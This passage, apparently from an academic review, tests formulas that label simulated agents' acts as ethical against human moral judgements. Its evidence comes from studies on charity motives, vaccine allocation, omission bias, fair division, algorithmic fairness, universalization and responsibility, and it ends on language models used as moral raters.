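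Another missing variable is what the helper could have known. In the 1970s, many people in Bangladesh drank from ponds and rivers that spread diarrhoeal disease. UNICEF and the government promoted tube wells, narrow pipes that draw up groundwater, which contains far fewer germs. But much of the groundwater contained natural arsenic, which can cause skin lesions and cancer in people who drink it for years. In a 2000 article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Allan Smith and colleagues estimated that 35 to 77 million people were at risk. They noted that standard water tests did not include arsenic when the wells were installed.

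If a well built in 1975 and an equally contaminated one built in 2005 do the same good and the same harm, they change W by the same amount and receive the same label. Most people would presumably excuse the first builder but blame the second for not bothering to test the water. Cushman's belief variable would not distinguish the builders either, because both may sincerely have believed the water was safe. The formula would need to include the risks each builder could reasonably have foreseen.

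Responsibility for checking matters too, although a well's effect on W does not depend on whose job it was to test the water. A Bangladeshi villager sued the parent body of the British Geological Survey, whose scientists had analysed well water in 1992 without testing for arsenic. The House of Lords rejected the claim in 2006, ruling that the scientists owed him no duty of care.

### Help for gain

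The village formula also leaves out whether the nurse is paid. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) found that people sometimes think worse of self-interested charity than of self-interest alone. In their first experiment, participants read about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection, and does a good job. For some participants the workplace was a homeless shelter, and for others it was a coffee shop. On a scale from 1 to 9, the man's morality averaged 4.75 at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop. Participants rated the benefit of his work at 6.33 for the shelter and 5.83 for the coffee shop, but this difference was not statistically significant.

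This is close to the ideal test, and the result is a problem for any label based on benefit. People saw at least as much good in the shelter work but judged the volunteer to be less moral than the person in the other story. A fixed penalty for selfish motives would not correct the formula, because the motive was the same in both stories. The penalty would have to apply only to charitable acts, or more heavily to them.

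In another experiment, participants chose between two promoters for a fundraising event. One charged a flat $10,000, and the other took 5 per cent of what he raised. Participants who imagined running a charity would forgo an average of $173,470 in funds rather than hire the promoter on commission, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a company.

The effect depends on which alternative people have in mind. Newman and Cain also described a business owner who spent millions to attract customers. Participants rated him as less moral if he gave the money to charity (5.70) than if he spent it on advertising (6.34), though this difference just missed statistical significance. When participants were reminded that he could have chosen the other option, the order reversed, with 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising. The donation was the same with and without the reminder, so the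 donation's effect on W can't explain the change in ratings.

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) repeated the shelter experiment with 798 people and again found lower ratings at the shelter (4.63) than at the coffee shop (5.33). It also added a version in which the man tells the woman, before he starts, that he is only there because he wants to date her. The ratings became almost identical, at 5.07 and 5.09. Hafenbrädl's explanation is that people reserve praise and trust for help that involves some sacrifice, and resent those who seem to claim them without making one. If so, the formula also needs to account for whether the helper was open about the motive.

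In the donate-or-steal model of Hegde and colleagues, ethical agents grow rich because donating improves their reputation, which is the kind of reward Hafenbrädl describes. Raters who assumed that the agents donated to gain that reward might think less of them. The agents actually have no motive, since they donate with a fixed probability, but a rater who saw only the donations would not know that.

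### Who gets the help

Suppose the nurse has one dose left, which would give her own child 4 units of welfare or a stranger's child 5. Under W, giving it to the stranger's child is better. *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) studied choices of this kind. People generally approved of helping both those close to the helper and those socially distant. But when helping distant people did more good and used up resources that could have helped someone closer, people found it less morally acceptable. The published version adds that such choices lowered people's opinion of the helper's relationships.

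In these cases, W favours the option that people find less acceptable. W leaves out the relationship between helper and recipient. That relationship matters mainly when the dose has a competing use, so a program would also have to record what else the nurse could have done with it.

People's priorities for vaccine allocation may be further evidence against the formula. In *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities*, Duch, Roope and colleagues (2021) asked 15,536 adults to choose between pairs of hypothetical recipients. Each person made eight choices, and the recipients varied randomly in occupation, age, income, risk of catching and spreading the virus, and risk of dying from it. A key worker was about 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than someone who was not working. High risk of transmission or death added about 15 points,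 and being over 65 rather than under 26 added about 10. In most of the countries, people also favoured recipients with lower incomes.

These results are strong evidence against a type label, since "provide vaccine" covers every recipient equally, but much weaker evidence against W. Vaccinating someone who is likely to die or to infect others usually produces more welfare, and vaccinating a nurse or a bus driver may too. A formula that calculated these benefits accurately might reproduce much of the pattern in participants' answers. Participants also said only who should be vaccinated first, and most would presumably consider either vaccination ethical.

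Stronger evidence comes from preferences that have little to do with medical benefit. *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) found that survey respondents considered citizens more deserving than non-citizens, and those who signed up early more deserving than latecomers. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reported that 67 per cent of respondents to an American survey in April 2021 wanted enough vaccine for people in the United States even if developing countries had to wait longer.

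Need can matter more than nationality when people have to weigh the two. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* describes an earlier experiment in Germany and the United States, in which participants strongly favoured sending vaccines to countries with more deaths and fewer intensive care beds, even when they imagined that they or a vulnerable relative were still waiting for a vaccine. So the recipient's nationality may belong in the formula, but its weight seems to depend on how researchers ask the question.

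*Immune Moral Models* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) examines a case where helping more people means breaking a rule. A volunteer at a vaccination centre can follow the government's schedule or give some doses to local celebrities, who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. Giving doses to the celebrities would help protect 300 people who cannot be vaccinated, but those next in line would wait two more weeks. Each of the 156 participants read one of three versions of the case. They then stated the largest share of scheduled people they would make wait and the smallest share of the community that the celebrities would have to persuade.

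| People next in line | Risk from waiting | Largest share to delay | Smallest share to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline health workers | High | 22% | 33% |
| People over 75 | Medium | 35% | 43% |
| People aged 50 to 75 | Low | 50% | 44% |

The differences in the last column were not statistically significant. Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that people do not simply maximise total welfare, arguing that a pure utilitarian would give all the doses to celebrities in every version. That does not seem right, because waiting reduces welfare more when those who wait are in greater danger, so a utilitarian also has reason to delay fewer health workers. The story does not give enough information to calculate total welfare.

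The experiment raises problems for simpler labels. A type label does not account for those who wait, and under a rule label every departure from the schedule would be wrong, however low the risk. But the questionnaire did not accept an answer of zero, so participants who thought that breaking the rule was always wrong could not say so.

### When the vaccine itself kills

The experiments in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) are the closest match to the village's vaccine label. Ritov and Baron told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students stated the highest death rate from the vaccine that the government should accept in a compulsory programme.

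If nine children in 10,000 die from the vaccine instead of ten from the disease, the programme saves one life. Only 9 per cent of the students would accept a risk that high, and 23 per cent would accept no risk at all. In a second version, the children who would die from the vaccine were the same ones who would have died from the disease, and 47 per cent of the students accepted nine deaths. Sixty-eight per cent tolerated a higher risk in this version than in the first, and 4 per cent tolerated a lower one.

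The number of deaths with the programme is the same in both versions, and so is the number without it. W therefore cannot distinguish the versions if it counts each child's death as an equal loss. The students cared whether the vaccine killed children who would otherwise have lived, but the formula has no variable for who is harmed or what harms them.

A second experiment supports this reading. On average, participants would vaccinate their own child if up to 5.5 in 10,000 vaccinated children died of side effects. They would accept up to 7.1 deaths per 10,000 if the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the disease. Children die in both cases, but the vaccine causes the deaths only in the first. One participant wrote of feeling "more responsible" for a death from the vaccine than for one from the disease.

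Ritov and Baron call this pattern omission bias, a tendency to prefer harmful inaction to less harmful action. Their samples were small, and all the choices were hypothetical. Some students also objected to compulsion, saying that the government cannot force parents to give a child something that might kill it. That objection is about consent. Duch and colleagues later found that public opinion on compulsory Covid vaccination was highly polarised in some developed countries. But compulsion can't explain the difference between the two versions in the first experiment, since the programme was compulsory in both.

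### Adding the missing variables

A programmer could reply that none of this counts against formulas in general. If intention, consent, the recipient and foreseeable risk matter, the formula can include them. Some are easy to add. A vaccination adds 4 to W if it works and subtracts 1 if the child is already immune. The programmer could replace the actual change in W with the change the nurse should have expected. If the probability that the child is immune is q, the expected change is

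4(1 − q) − 1·q = 4 − 5q,

which is above zero as long as q is below 0.8. A nurse who had good reason to put the chance at one in ten would get the label even if she was unlucky. By taking q from the evidence she could have gathered, and not from her own guess, the programmer could also deal with the careless well-builder.

The program lacks other variables entirely. The village records each person's welfare, so a formula could easily account for who gains and who loses, but the village doesn't record why the nurse acts or whether the child's parents agreed. To include motive or consent in the label, the programmer would first have to build agents that have motives and can refuse.

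Some evidence suggests the expanded formula could be fairly simple. In Cushman's experiment, belief, desire and outcome together explained 86 per cent of the variation in wrongness ratings and 85 per cent in blame ratings, and their effects were mostly additive. Two interactions in the blame ratings were statistically significant, but each explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation. A weighted sum of the three factors might therefore predict ratings of new stories. But Cushman varied only those factors in the stories, so the result is weak evidence about acts that differ in other ways.

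The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no variable added. Cushman collected an average of 20 ratings for each of 64 scenarios, made by writing eight stories in all eight combinations of three such variables. With ten variables, the same design would need 1,024 × 8 × 20 = 163,840 ratings. That would be expensive but possible, since Duch and colleagues collected 124,288 choices. Researchers would need far fewer ratings if the variables' effects simply added up, but they would have to test combinations to find out.

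Particularist philosophers think that adding variables will never produce a complete formula. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, for example, but the pleasure a torturer takes in cruelty makes the act worse. On this view, the programmer can't give pleasure a fixed weight, and any list of exceptions will have exceptions of its own. Ramanayake and colleagues make the point more practically, saying that designers can hardly anticipate every situation in which a rule needs an exception.

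The tainted-altruism experiments partly support the particularists. When the volunteer gained personally, participants rated him lower at the shelter than at the coffee shop, but not when he was open about the gain. Yet a rule can also describe this pattern by lowering the rating when an act is charitable, the helper gains from it, and the helper hides the gain. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles against Dancy, argue in general that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. To refute them, a particularist has to show that no finite list of conditions is complete, and no finite set of experiments could show that.

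Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that people could detect, it would be hard to explain how they do this. A particularist can reply that people may recognise the pattern without being able to state it. That would explain how people learn, but it would not give a programmer the formula they need.

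A simulation has a finite number of variables, so two donations that match in every variable of the donate-or-steal model do not differ in any other way within it. A particularist therefore cannot appeal to some further difference between them. But raters will imagine motives and circumstances that the program never contained, which limits what anyone can conclude about the simulated act from their judgements.

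### Judgements that may be mistaken

A label may be sound even when it doesn't match people's judgement, because that judgement sometimes depends on how the researcher presents the case. In a third condition of Newman and Cain's first experiment, participants read about both the shelter and the coffee shop. They then rated the volunteer about equally moral in both places (5.11 and 5.33), and the shelter work as clearly more beneficial. On reflection, few people seem to think that helping the homeless makes a selfish man worse, so a programmer would have good reason to leave that part of the effect out of a label.

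A judgement may also rest on a false belief. People tend to expect impartial altruists, who help strangers as readily as friends, to be worse partners in close relationships. But Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, asked such people's actual partners and found no sign that their relationships were worse. This evidence should change the mind of someone who disapproves of helping strangers only because they expect the helper's friends to suffer, but not of someone who thinks people owe more to their own family.

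Ritov and Baron found a result that looks even more like a mistake, because it is hard to think of a principle that would justify it. They told participants that only 100 children in every 10,000 could die from the vaccine, that no test could identify these children, and that the death rate from the flu was unchanged. Participants chose the overall vaccine death rate they would accept, so this information did not affect their own child's chances. Even so, the average rate they accepted fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per 10,000.

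Omission bias is harder to classify. It persists when people see both cases, since the students in the first experiment considered both versions of the compulsory programme and many still answered differently. Several gave the difference between the versions as their reason. Ritov and Baron therefore rely on a moral argument to call the bias a mistake. If someone must either kill five people or let ten die, with everyone drawn at random from the same population, each person is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing. Each would prefer the decision-maker to act, so refusing to act goes against everyone's wishes.

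The argument is strong when nobody knows who will die and everyone would accept the gamble. It is weaker when some people refuse, as some parents do, because those people have not consented to the vaccine's risk. Ritov and Baron reply that defenders of the distinction between acting and not acting merely appeal to intuition, which is the thing in dispute. But the principle that one should do whatever everyone would prefer also needs support, and its appeal is partly intuitive. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether vaccination research has found either an omission or a bias.

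Calling the students biased is suspiciously convenient for someone defending W. W treats the two versions of the programme as equal, so the students made a mistake only if W was right to ignore who was killed, which is what the comparison was supposed to test. Someone could defend any formula, even one that labelled theft ethical, by calling each unwelcome verdict a bias. The effects of presentation and of the useless information about susceptible children are different, because people can recognise those as errors without first accepting W.

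Researchers could therefore correct ratings for errors that the raters would acknowledge, and report agreement with and without the disputed cases. Whether a label should match the judgements people still hold after these corrections depends on what researchers want the match to prove.

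## Formal principles tested against people's verdicts

The charity and vaccination experiments showed which variables a formula might leave out. Other researchers start with a mathematical definition of a moral notion, such as a just division or a degree of responsibility, work out what it implies for particular cases, and compare this with people's answers. None of them was testing a simulation's ethical label, but a designer who wanted to validate one would have to do much the same.

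### Dividing fruit

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Both men value the fruit only for a certain vitamin. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of it from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from either.

A utilitarian formula maximises the total amount of vitamin, so Jones gets all the grapefruit (1,200 milligrams) and Smith gets all the avocados (600 milligrams). Maximin, the principle the RAWL·E agents use, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Under it, Smith also gets four of the grapefruit, and each man ends up with 800 milligrams. Splitting each kind of fruit equally gives each man 600 milligrams and wastes the six avocados that Jones can't use.

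Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Their entrance examination ended with a single question of this kind, and they chose among five divisions. Other applicants answered versions in which the same numbers had a different meaning. In a version about tastes, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. In a version about beliefs, nobody knew how much vitamin the fruit contained, and the numbers were only what each man believed.

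| Division (value to Jones, value to Smith) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fruit split equally (600, 600) | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| In between (600, 900) | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Maximin (800, 800) | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| In between (900, 750) | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| Utilitarian (1,200, 600) | 2% | 35% | 7% |

The gap widened when Yaari and Bar-Hillel cut Smith's number from 50 to 20. The maximin division now gives Smith more grapefruit to compensate, leaving Jones only four, while the utilitarian division stays the same. When the numbers described needs, 82 per cent of 146 people chose the maximin division. When they described tastes, only 6 per cent of 102 people chose it, and 47 per cent chose the utilitarian division. No formula that uses only these quantities can match both sets of answers.

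Even for needs, maximin matched most people's choices only over a certain range. When Smith's number was 9.1, maximin left Jones two of the 12 grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of 52 people chose that division. Another question about needs offered the same possible pairs of health benefits as the original, but the men now needed different vitamins, and Jones could use his only if he also got some of the vitamin found in avocados. Support for 800 each fell from 82 to 37 per cent, and support for 1,200 and 600 rose from 2 to 38 per cent. The second division may have gained support because it looked equal, since it now gave each man six avocados, the only fruit they both needed.

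Economists in Israel and the United States answered the original question much as the applicants did. But each applicant saw only one version, so nobody had to reconcile a maximin answer about vitamins with a utilitarian answer about tastes. People who saw both might have changed one answer or defended the difference.

These results pose a problem for Hegde and colleagues' donate-or-steal model because it doesn't specify what its units represent. People may want medicine to go to whoever has least, but treats to go to whoever enjoys them most.

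### Bargaining and donating

Recent work on bargaining has found a similar reversal. Suppose one person can earn $40 alone and another $20, but together they can earn $100. An equal split gives them $50 each. A split in proportion to what they can earn alone gives them about $67 and $33. The Nash bargaining solution gives each the same gain from cooperating. Cooperation adds $40, so each gains $20, and they end up with $60 and $40. According to *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties*, past experiments with two parties support all three principles. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, had earlier used cases like the grapefruit to study the proportional rule.

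Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked participants to judge the morally best way for two other people to divide a fixed amount. In one study the two parties negotiated over a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in another they could trade with a third party instead. In both, participants overwhelmingly favoured the party in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. In a closely matched story about a donation, the preference reversed, and people favoured equality or redistribution. The preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants in total.

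The donate-or-steal agents play a game for mutual gain and also make donations. A bargaining formula might match people's verdicts on how the agents divide the gains from the game but produce the opposite of their verdicts on the donations.

### Letting people vote on the rule

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had people choose directly between formulas. Four players receive different numbers of coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a formula then divides it among them. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 4, while the other three have 2 each and contribute both. The fund of 10 coins grows to 16.

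| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Koster and colleagues also learned a fourth rule from votes. They trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and one of the three rules in the table, and a majority voted for the learned rule in each comparison. The learned rule resembled the last rule in the table, but gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

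Because the groups were new, this is a fair test of whether the learned rule would be popular. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because the players voted on a rule that affected their own earnings. In a group like the one above, the three poorer players can form a majority for whichever rule pays them best. Researchers could separate moral judgement from self-interest by showing the same games to people who are not playing and asking them which rule is fairest.

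### Which algorithm discriminates more?

Researchers in machine learning have proposed many definitions of fairness for algorithms that make predictions about people, and some of these definitions cannot hold together. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked which definition best matches ordinary people's choices. They compared four:

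- Demographic parity requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group, for example as likely to reoffend.
- Error parity requires the same share of wrong predictions in each group.
- False negative parity looks only at those who do reoffend, and requires the algorithm to miss the same share of them in each group.
- False discovery parity looks only at those it flags, and requires the same share of them to be flagged wrongly in each group.

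In a hypothetical case, one of five women and three of five men reoffend. Two algorithms each misjudge two of the ten people.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Men flagged | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Female reoffenders missed | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Male reoffenders missed | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wrong predictions about women, men | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Algorithm B discriminates more under demographic parity because it flags twice as many men as women. Algorithm A discriminates more under false negative parity because it misses reoffenders only among the men. The two algorithms are equal under error parity.

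Srivastava and colleagues showed people pairs of this kind, in which both algorithms had the same overall accuracy, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. For each definition, they computed a score for how unequally each algorithm treats the groups, and assumed that someone who holds that definition will usually pick the algorithm with the higher score.

The researchers first treated all four definitions as equally likely for each participant, then updated the probabilities after every answer. Suppose someone who holds demographic parity would choose B nine times in ten, while someone who holds any other definition would choose at random. One answer of B raises the probability of demographic parity from 0.25 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375, and five such answers raise it to 0.86. The program chose each new question to separate the remaining definitions as well as possible. In the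 researchers' simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough, compared with at least 600 chosen at random.

The researchers preregistered their predictions that most people would care about equal false negative or false positive rates when the algorithm predicted crime, and about equal accuracy when it predicted skin cancer. Neither prediction held among the 100 participants in each scenario. Among those the method could classify with more than 80 per cent probability, demographic parity matched 80 per cent in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. No other definition matched more than 4 per cent, and the rest fitted none of the four definitions.

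People may have used demographic parity because it is the easiest definition to see, since it requires only counting the flagged people in each group, without checking who reoffended. To reduce this problem, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people per scenario a version showing the figures for every definition. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people's judgements in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe this as a majority in both scenarios, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

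The result is also specific to the word "discriminatory". In a separate survey, participants chose which of three algorithms was the most morally desirable to use. The most accurate was correct for 99 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women, and the most equal was correct for 86 per cent of each. Participants gave more weight to accuracy when lives or jail terms were at stake. People may therefore think a hospital should use the algorithm they consider more discriminatory.

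*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such research assumes people are good judges of what is fair. That assumption matters when choosing which algorithm to deploy, but researchers don't need it just to test whether a formula predicts people's answers.

### What if everyone did that?

The village formula compares W with and without one person's act. Suppose each of the four villagers can gain 2 units by drawing extra water for a garden, but if three or more do so, the well runs dry and every villager loses 5 units. If only the farmer draws extra water, W rises from 28 to 30, so the act is ethical by the formula. If all four do, W falls to 28 + 8 − 20 = 16. Many people would object to the farmer's act by asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

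Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this objection into a formula. It compares a world where nobody acts with one where everyone who wants to act feels free to:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ·[U(0) − U(n)] + β)).

Here n is the number of people who want to act, and U(n) is everyone's total welfare if they all act. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β allows for a general tendency to approve or disapprove. With τ = 0.2 and β = 0, the probability of judging the farmer's act acceptable is 0.60 if nobody else wants extra water, and 0.08 if all four villagers do. The farmer's act and its actual effects are the same in both cases.

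In the scenario used in the main experiments, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each catch far more. A few people can use it safely, but the fish will die out if too many do. John wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in catching more fish, while in the other they would all like to but hold back. Levine and colleagues wrote down several rival models and chose cases where the models' predictions differ.

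| Model of moral judgement | Does it matter how many others want the hook? | Does it matter whether heavy use would kill the fish? |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of John's act alone | No | No |
| Existing rules | No | No |
| How many others refrain | Yes | No |
| Universalization | Yes | Yes |
| Participants' answers | Yes: 76% accept it if none do, 44% if all do | Yes: 51% accept it if so, 93% if not |

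About 600 people took part in the first comparison and 250 in the second. In another version, John owned a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out. People were still much less accepting when everyone else wanted to do the same, so they were not thinking only of John's interests.

Individuals differed widely, which the averages do not show. In a further experiment, about 350 people each judged six versions of the story, in which between 0 and 19 others were interested. Fifty-five per cent accepted John's act every time and 18 per cent never did. Only 27 per cent changed their answers with the number of interested people, and their approval dropped mainly where the fish would begin to die. Levine and colleagues fitted their formula to this last group, and it matches their answers well, but a label based on it would differ from most participants' judgements in some cases. The researchers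 excluded about half of the people recruited for this experiment because they failed control questions, some of which checked whether they accepted the story's premises.

*Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea and found a similar division. The study examined whether people judge an act by imagining what the parties would agree to or by applying a simple rule. About a third of participants consistently followed the rule, another third consistently imagined the bargain, and the remaining third used the rule when little was at stake and the bargain when the stakes were high.

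The fishing story states the consequences outright, but *How do People Universalize?* examines cases where people must work them out. To decide whether someone may jump a queue, a person would have to imagine how a whole crowd would behave if nobody respected queues. The study simulates such crowds, varying how far ahead the agents plan and how they expect others to act, and compares the simulations with people's judgements.

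### Degrees of responsibility

Comparing outcomes with and without a single act also fails when several people together do more than enough. Suppose a starving agent needs 6 units of food and 11 others give 1 unit each. If any one of them had given nothing, the agent would still have had 10 units and survived, so by this comparison none of the 11 gifts did any good.

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that handles such cases:

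responsibility = 1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to what actually happened that would make the outcome depend on the person in question. For any one donor, the outcome would depend on their gift if only five of the other ten had given. That takes five changes, so each donor's responsibility is 1/6. If exactly six agents had given, every gift would have been necessary, and each donor's responsibility would be 1. The shares don't have to add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election, where a voter on the winning side bears more responsibility for a 6–5 result than for an 11–0 one.

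Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the formula in 2010 with a game in which each participant counted triangles alongside three computer players and then assigned responsibility for the team's result. They varied the rule for combining individual answers into that result. The formula makes each successful player 1/2 responsible for a win if one correct answer is enough and two players succeed, but fully responsible if all four have to succeed and do. Participants' ratings varied with these rules, and the formula predicted the ratings better than the other models tested.

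*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) later tested more complicated cases, using teams where some players were complements, who had to succeed together, and others were substitutes, either of whom was enough. In three experiments, people blamed a player who failed more if the player's complement had succeeded than if the substitute had. This makes sense, because after a complement succeeds, the player's own success would have made a difference.

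The formula also uses only what happened, although people seem to care how much a player mattered beforehand. Suppose one team needs both of its players to succeed, and both do. Another team needs only one player to succeed, and only Ann does. The formula gives Ann and each player on the first team a responsibility of 1, but before the game Ann's team could have won without her. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, therefore added a second factor, criticality, for how important a person seems to the outcome before anyone acts. They report that a new experiment supports the combined model.

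Criticality then had to be defined. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that people seem to judge how critical a player is by the credit they expect the player to earn if the team succeeds, and to disregard the possibility of failure. In later work, Gerstenberg describes a model that predicts responsibility judgements about helping and hindering by simulating what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

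None of these formulas is a complete account of blame. Lagnado and colleagues discuss a siege in London where three police marksmen shot a man who was aiming a gun at them. Any of the shots could have killed him, so by the formula each marksman is 1/3 responsible, but the inquest found that the police had fired lawfully. Chockler and Halpern's separate definition of blame takes account of what a person believed but leaves out intentions.

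### Why a good fit does not transfer

The most successful of these formulas cover a narrow domain, such as vitamins, fishing or team games. They predict an amount or a probability, so researchers can measure how far off they are. Researchers also test them against other formulas on the same cases, which makes it harder to dismiss a good fit as something any sensible formula would achieve.

The narrow domain also makes the fit easier to achieve. Yaari and Bar-Hillel told respondents that only the fruit's vitamins mattered, and Levine and colleagues excluded people who did not accept their story's premises. Participants had little to judge by except the variables in the formulas. Comparing formulas also identifies only the best of those included. Srivastava and colleagues say they assumed that at least one of their definitions represented human judgement well. When they removed demographic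 parity and tested other definitions, they could not confidently classify most participants.

A formula can match people's judgements in one domain and fail badly in another. Suppose a designer uses maximin to label the transfers in a simulation, half of which are medicine and half treats. If people respond as they did when Smith's number was 20, 82 per cent will agree with the label on medicine and 6 per cent with the label on treats. Reporting only the average, 44 per cent, would hide this difference.

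People also recognise that different principles apply to different wrongs. Levine and colleagues asked participants whether "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincingly explained why various acts were wrong. Participants agreed that it did in 77 per cent of responses about acts such as overfishing, but in only 29 per cent of responses about unfair acts such as refusing to share.

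A general label "ethical" would therefore need a further rule for deciding which formula applies to which act, and none of these studies tests one. The studies also asked people different questions. Depending on the study, participants judged what was just, discriminatory, acceptable or blameworthy, or voted for a rule they wanted to play under. An act can be acceptable without being especially ethical, and a person can be fully responsible for something good.

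### What a simulation's designer could borrow

Designers could start by replacing the label "ethical" with a narrower one, such as "distributes medicine by maximin", which researchers can test with a few hundred people. A simulation could have several such labels for different kinds of act.

A simulation is also well suited to computing universalization because it already contains the other agents. A designer can run one copy of the society in which everyone who wants to perform an act does so, run another in which nobody does, and compare the outcomes. People can only guess at such consequences, a point made in the queue-jumping study. They may therefore reject a label only because they expect different effects from those the program computes.

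To check for this, Levine and colleagues asked a separate group how much better or worse off everyone would be if various numbers of people used the hook. The formula predicted judgements better with these estimates than with the idealised consequences the researchers had assumed. A designer could likewise ask raters how they think an act affected everyone's welfare. If the formula predicts moral judgements with the raters' estimates but not with the program's figures, the moral principle may be right and the disagreement may be about facts.

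Designers should also fit formulas to each rater's verdicts before averaging. If half the raters follow maximin and half follow the utilitarian formula, a mixture of the two may fit the average without describing any individual rater. Srivastava and colleagues' adaptive method makes individual fitting practical, because it can classify a person with about 20 questions.

The most useful step for the donate-or-steal model would be to describe the same transfer of 20 units to different raters as medicine, as concert tickets or as one side's share of a negotiated deal, and compare how well the same formulas match their judgements of each version. If a different formula matches best each time, the program needs a variable that records what is being transferred, and the label has to depend on that variable.

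## Language models in place of human raters

A simulation can produce far more acts than people can rate. In the larger run by Hegde and colleagues, 550 agents each had a 5 per cent chance of a moral interaction in each of 1,500 iterations, which comes to about 41,000 donations and thefts. Ten ratings of each would mean more than 400,000 judgements. When the agents are language models, they can also do things that nobody listed in advance, such as promising food and then delivering half of it. A formula needs numbers or a fixed list of action types, whereas a language model can judge the written record directly, in seconds.

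Researchers already use language models for related tasks. *Why Are We Moral?* used GPT-5 to infer the agents' moral types, and the intensity labels that Zhang and colleagues checked came from a language model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score whether other models' advice upheld moral values such as care and fairness.

The village formula labels an act ethical when it raises W, the villagers' total welfare. A designer who uses a language model as the judge replaces that label with the model's output. The new label may well be closer to what people think, since the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. But nobody can list the variables it depends on, as one can for W, so comparing it with people's judgements is almost the only way to check it.

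### High correlations

The best-known evidence in favour is a 2023 experiment in which Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming someone. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, and that the correlation held across ages and genders. A formula like W could not rate most such scenarios, because they don't come with welfare levels.

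Schröder and colleagues found the same agreement with 30 of these scenarios. People and four language models rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.99.

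These correlations are less impressive than they look, because all 30 acts were clear cases. On average, people rated 16 of them between 2.4 and 3.4, and the other 14 between −3.5 and −2. If a rater simply gave +1 to the first 16 and −1 to the other 14, its scores would also correlate with people's at about 0.99. Dillion and colleagues' full set probably contained more acts in between.

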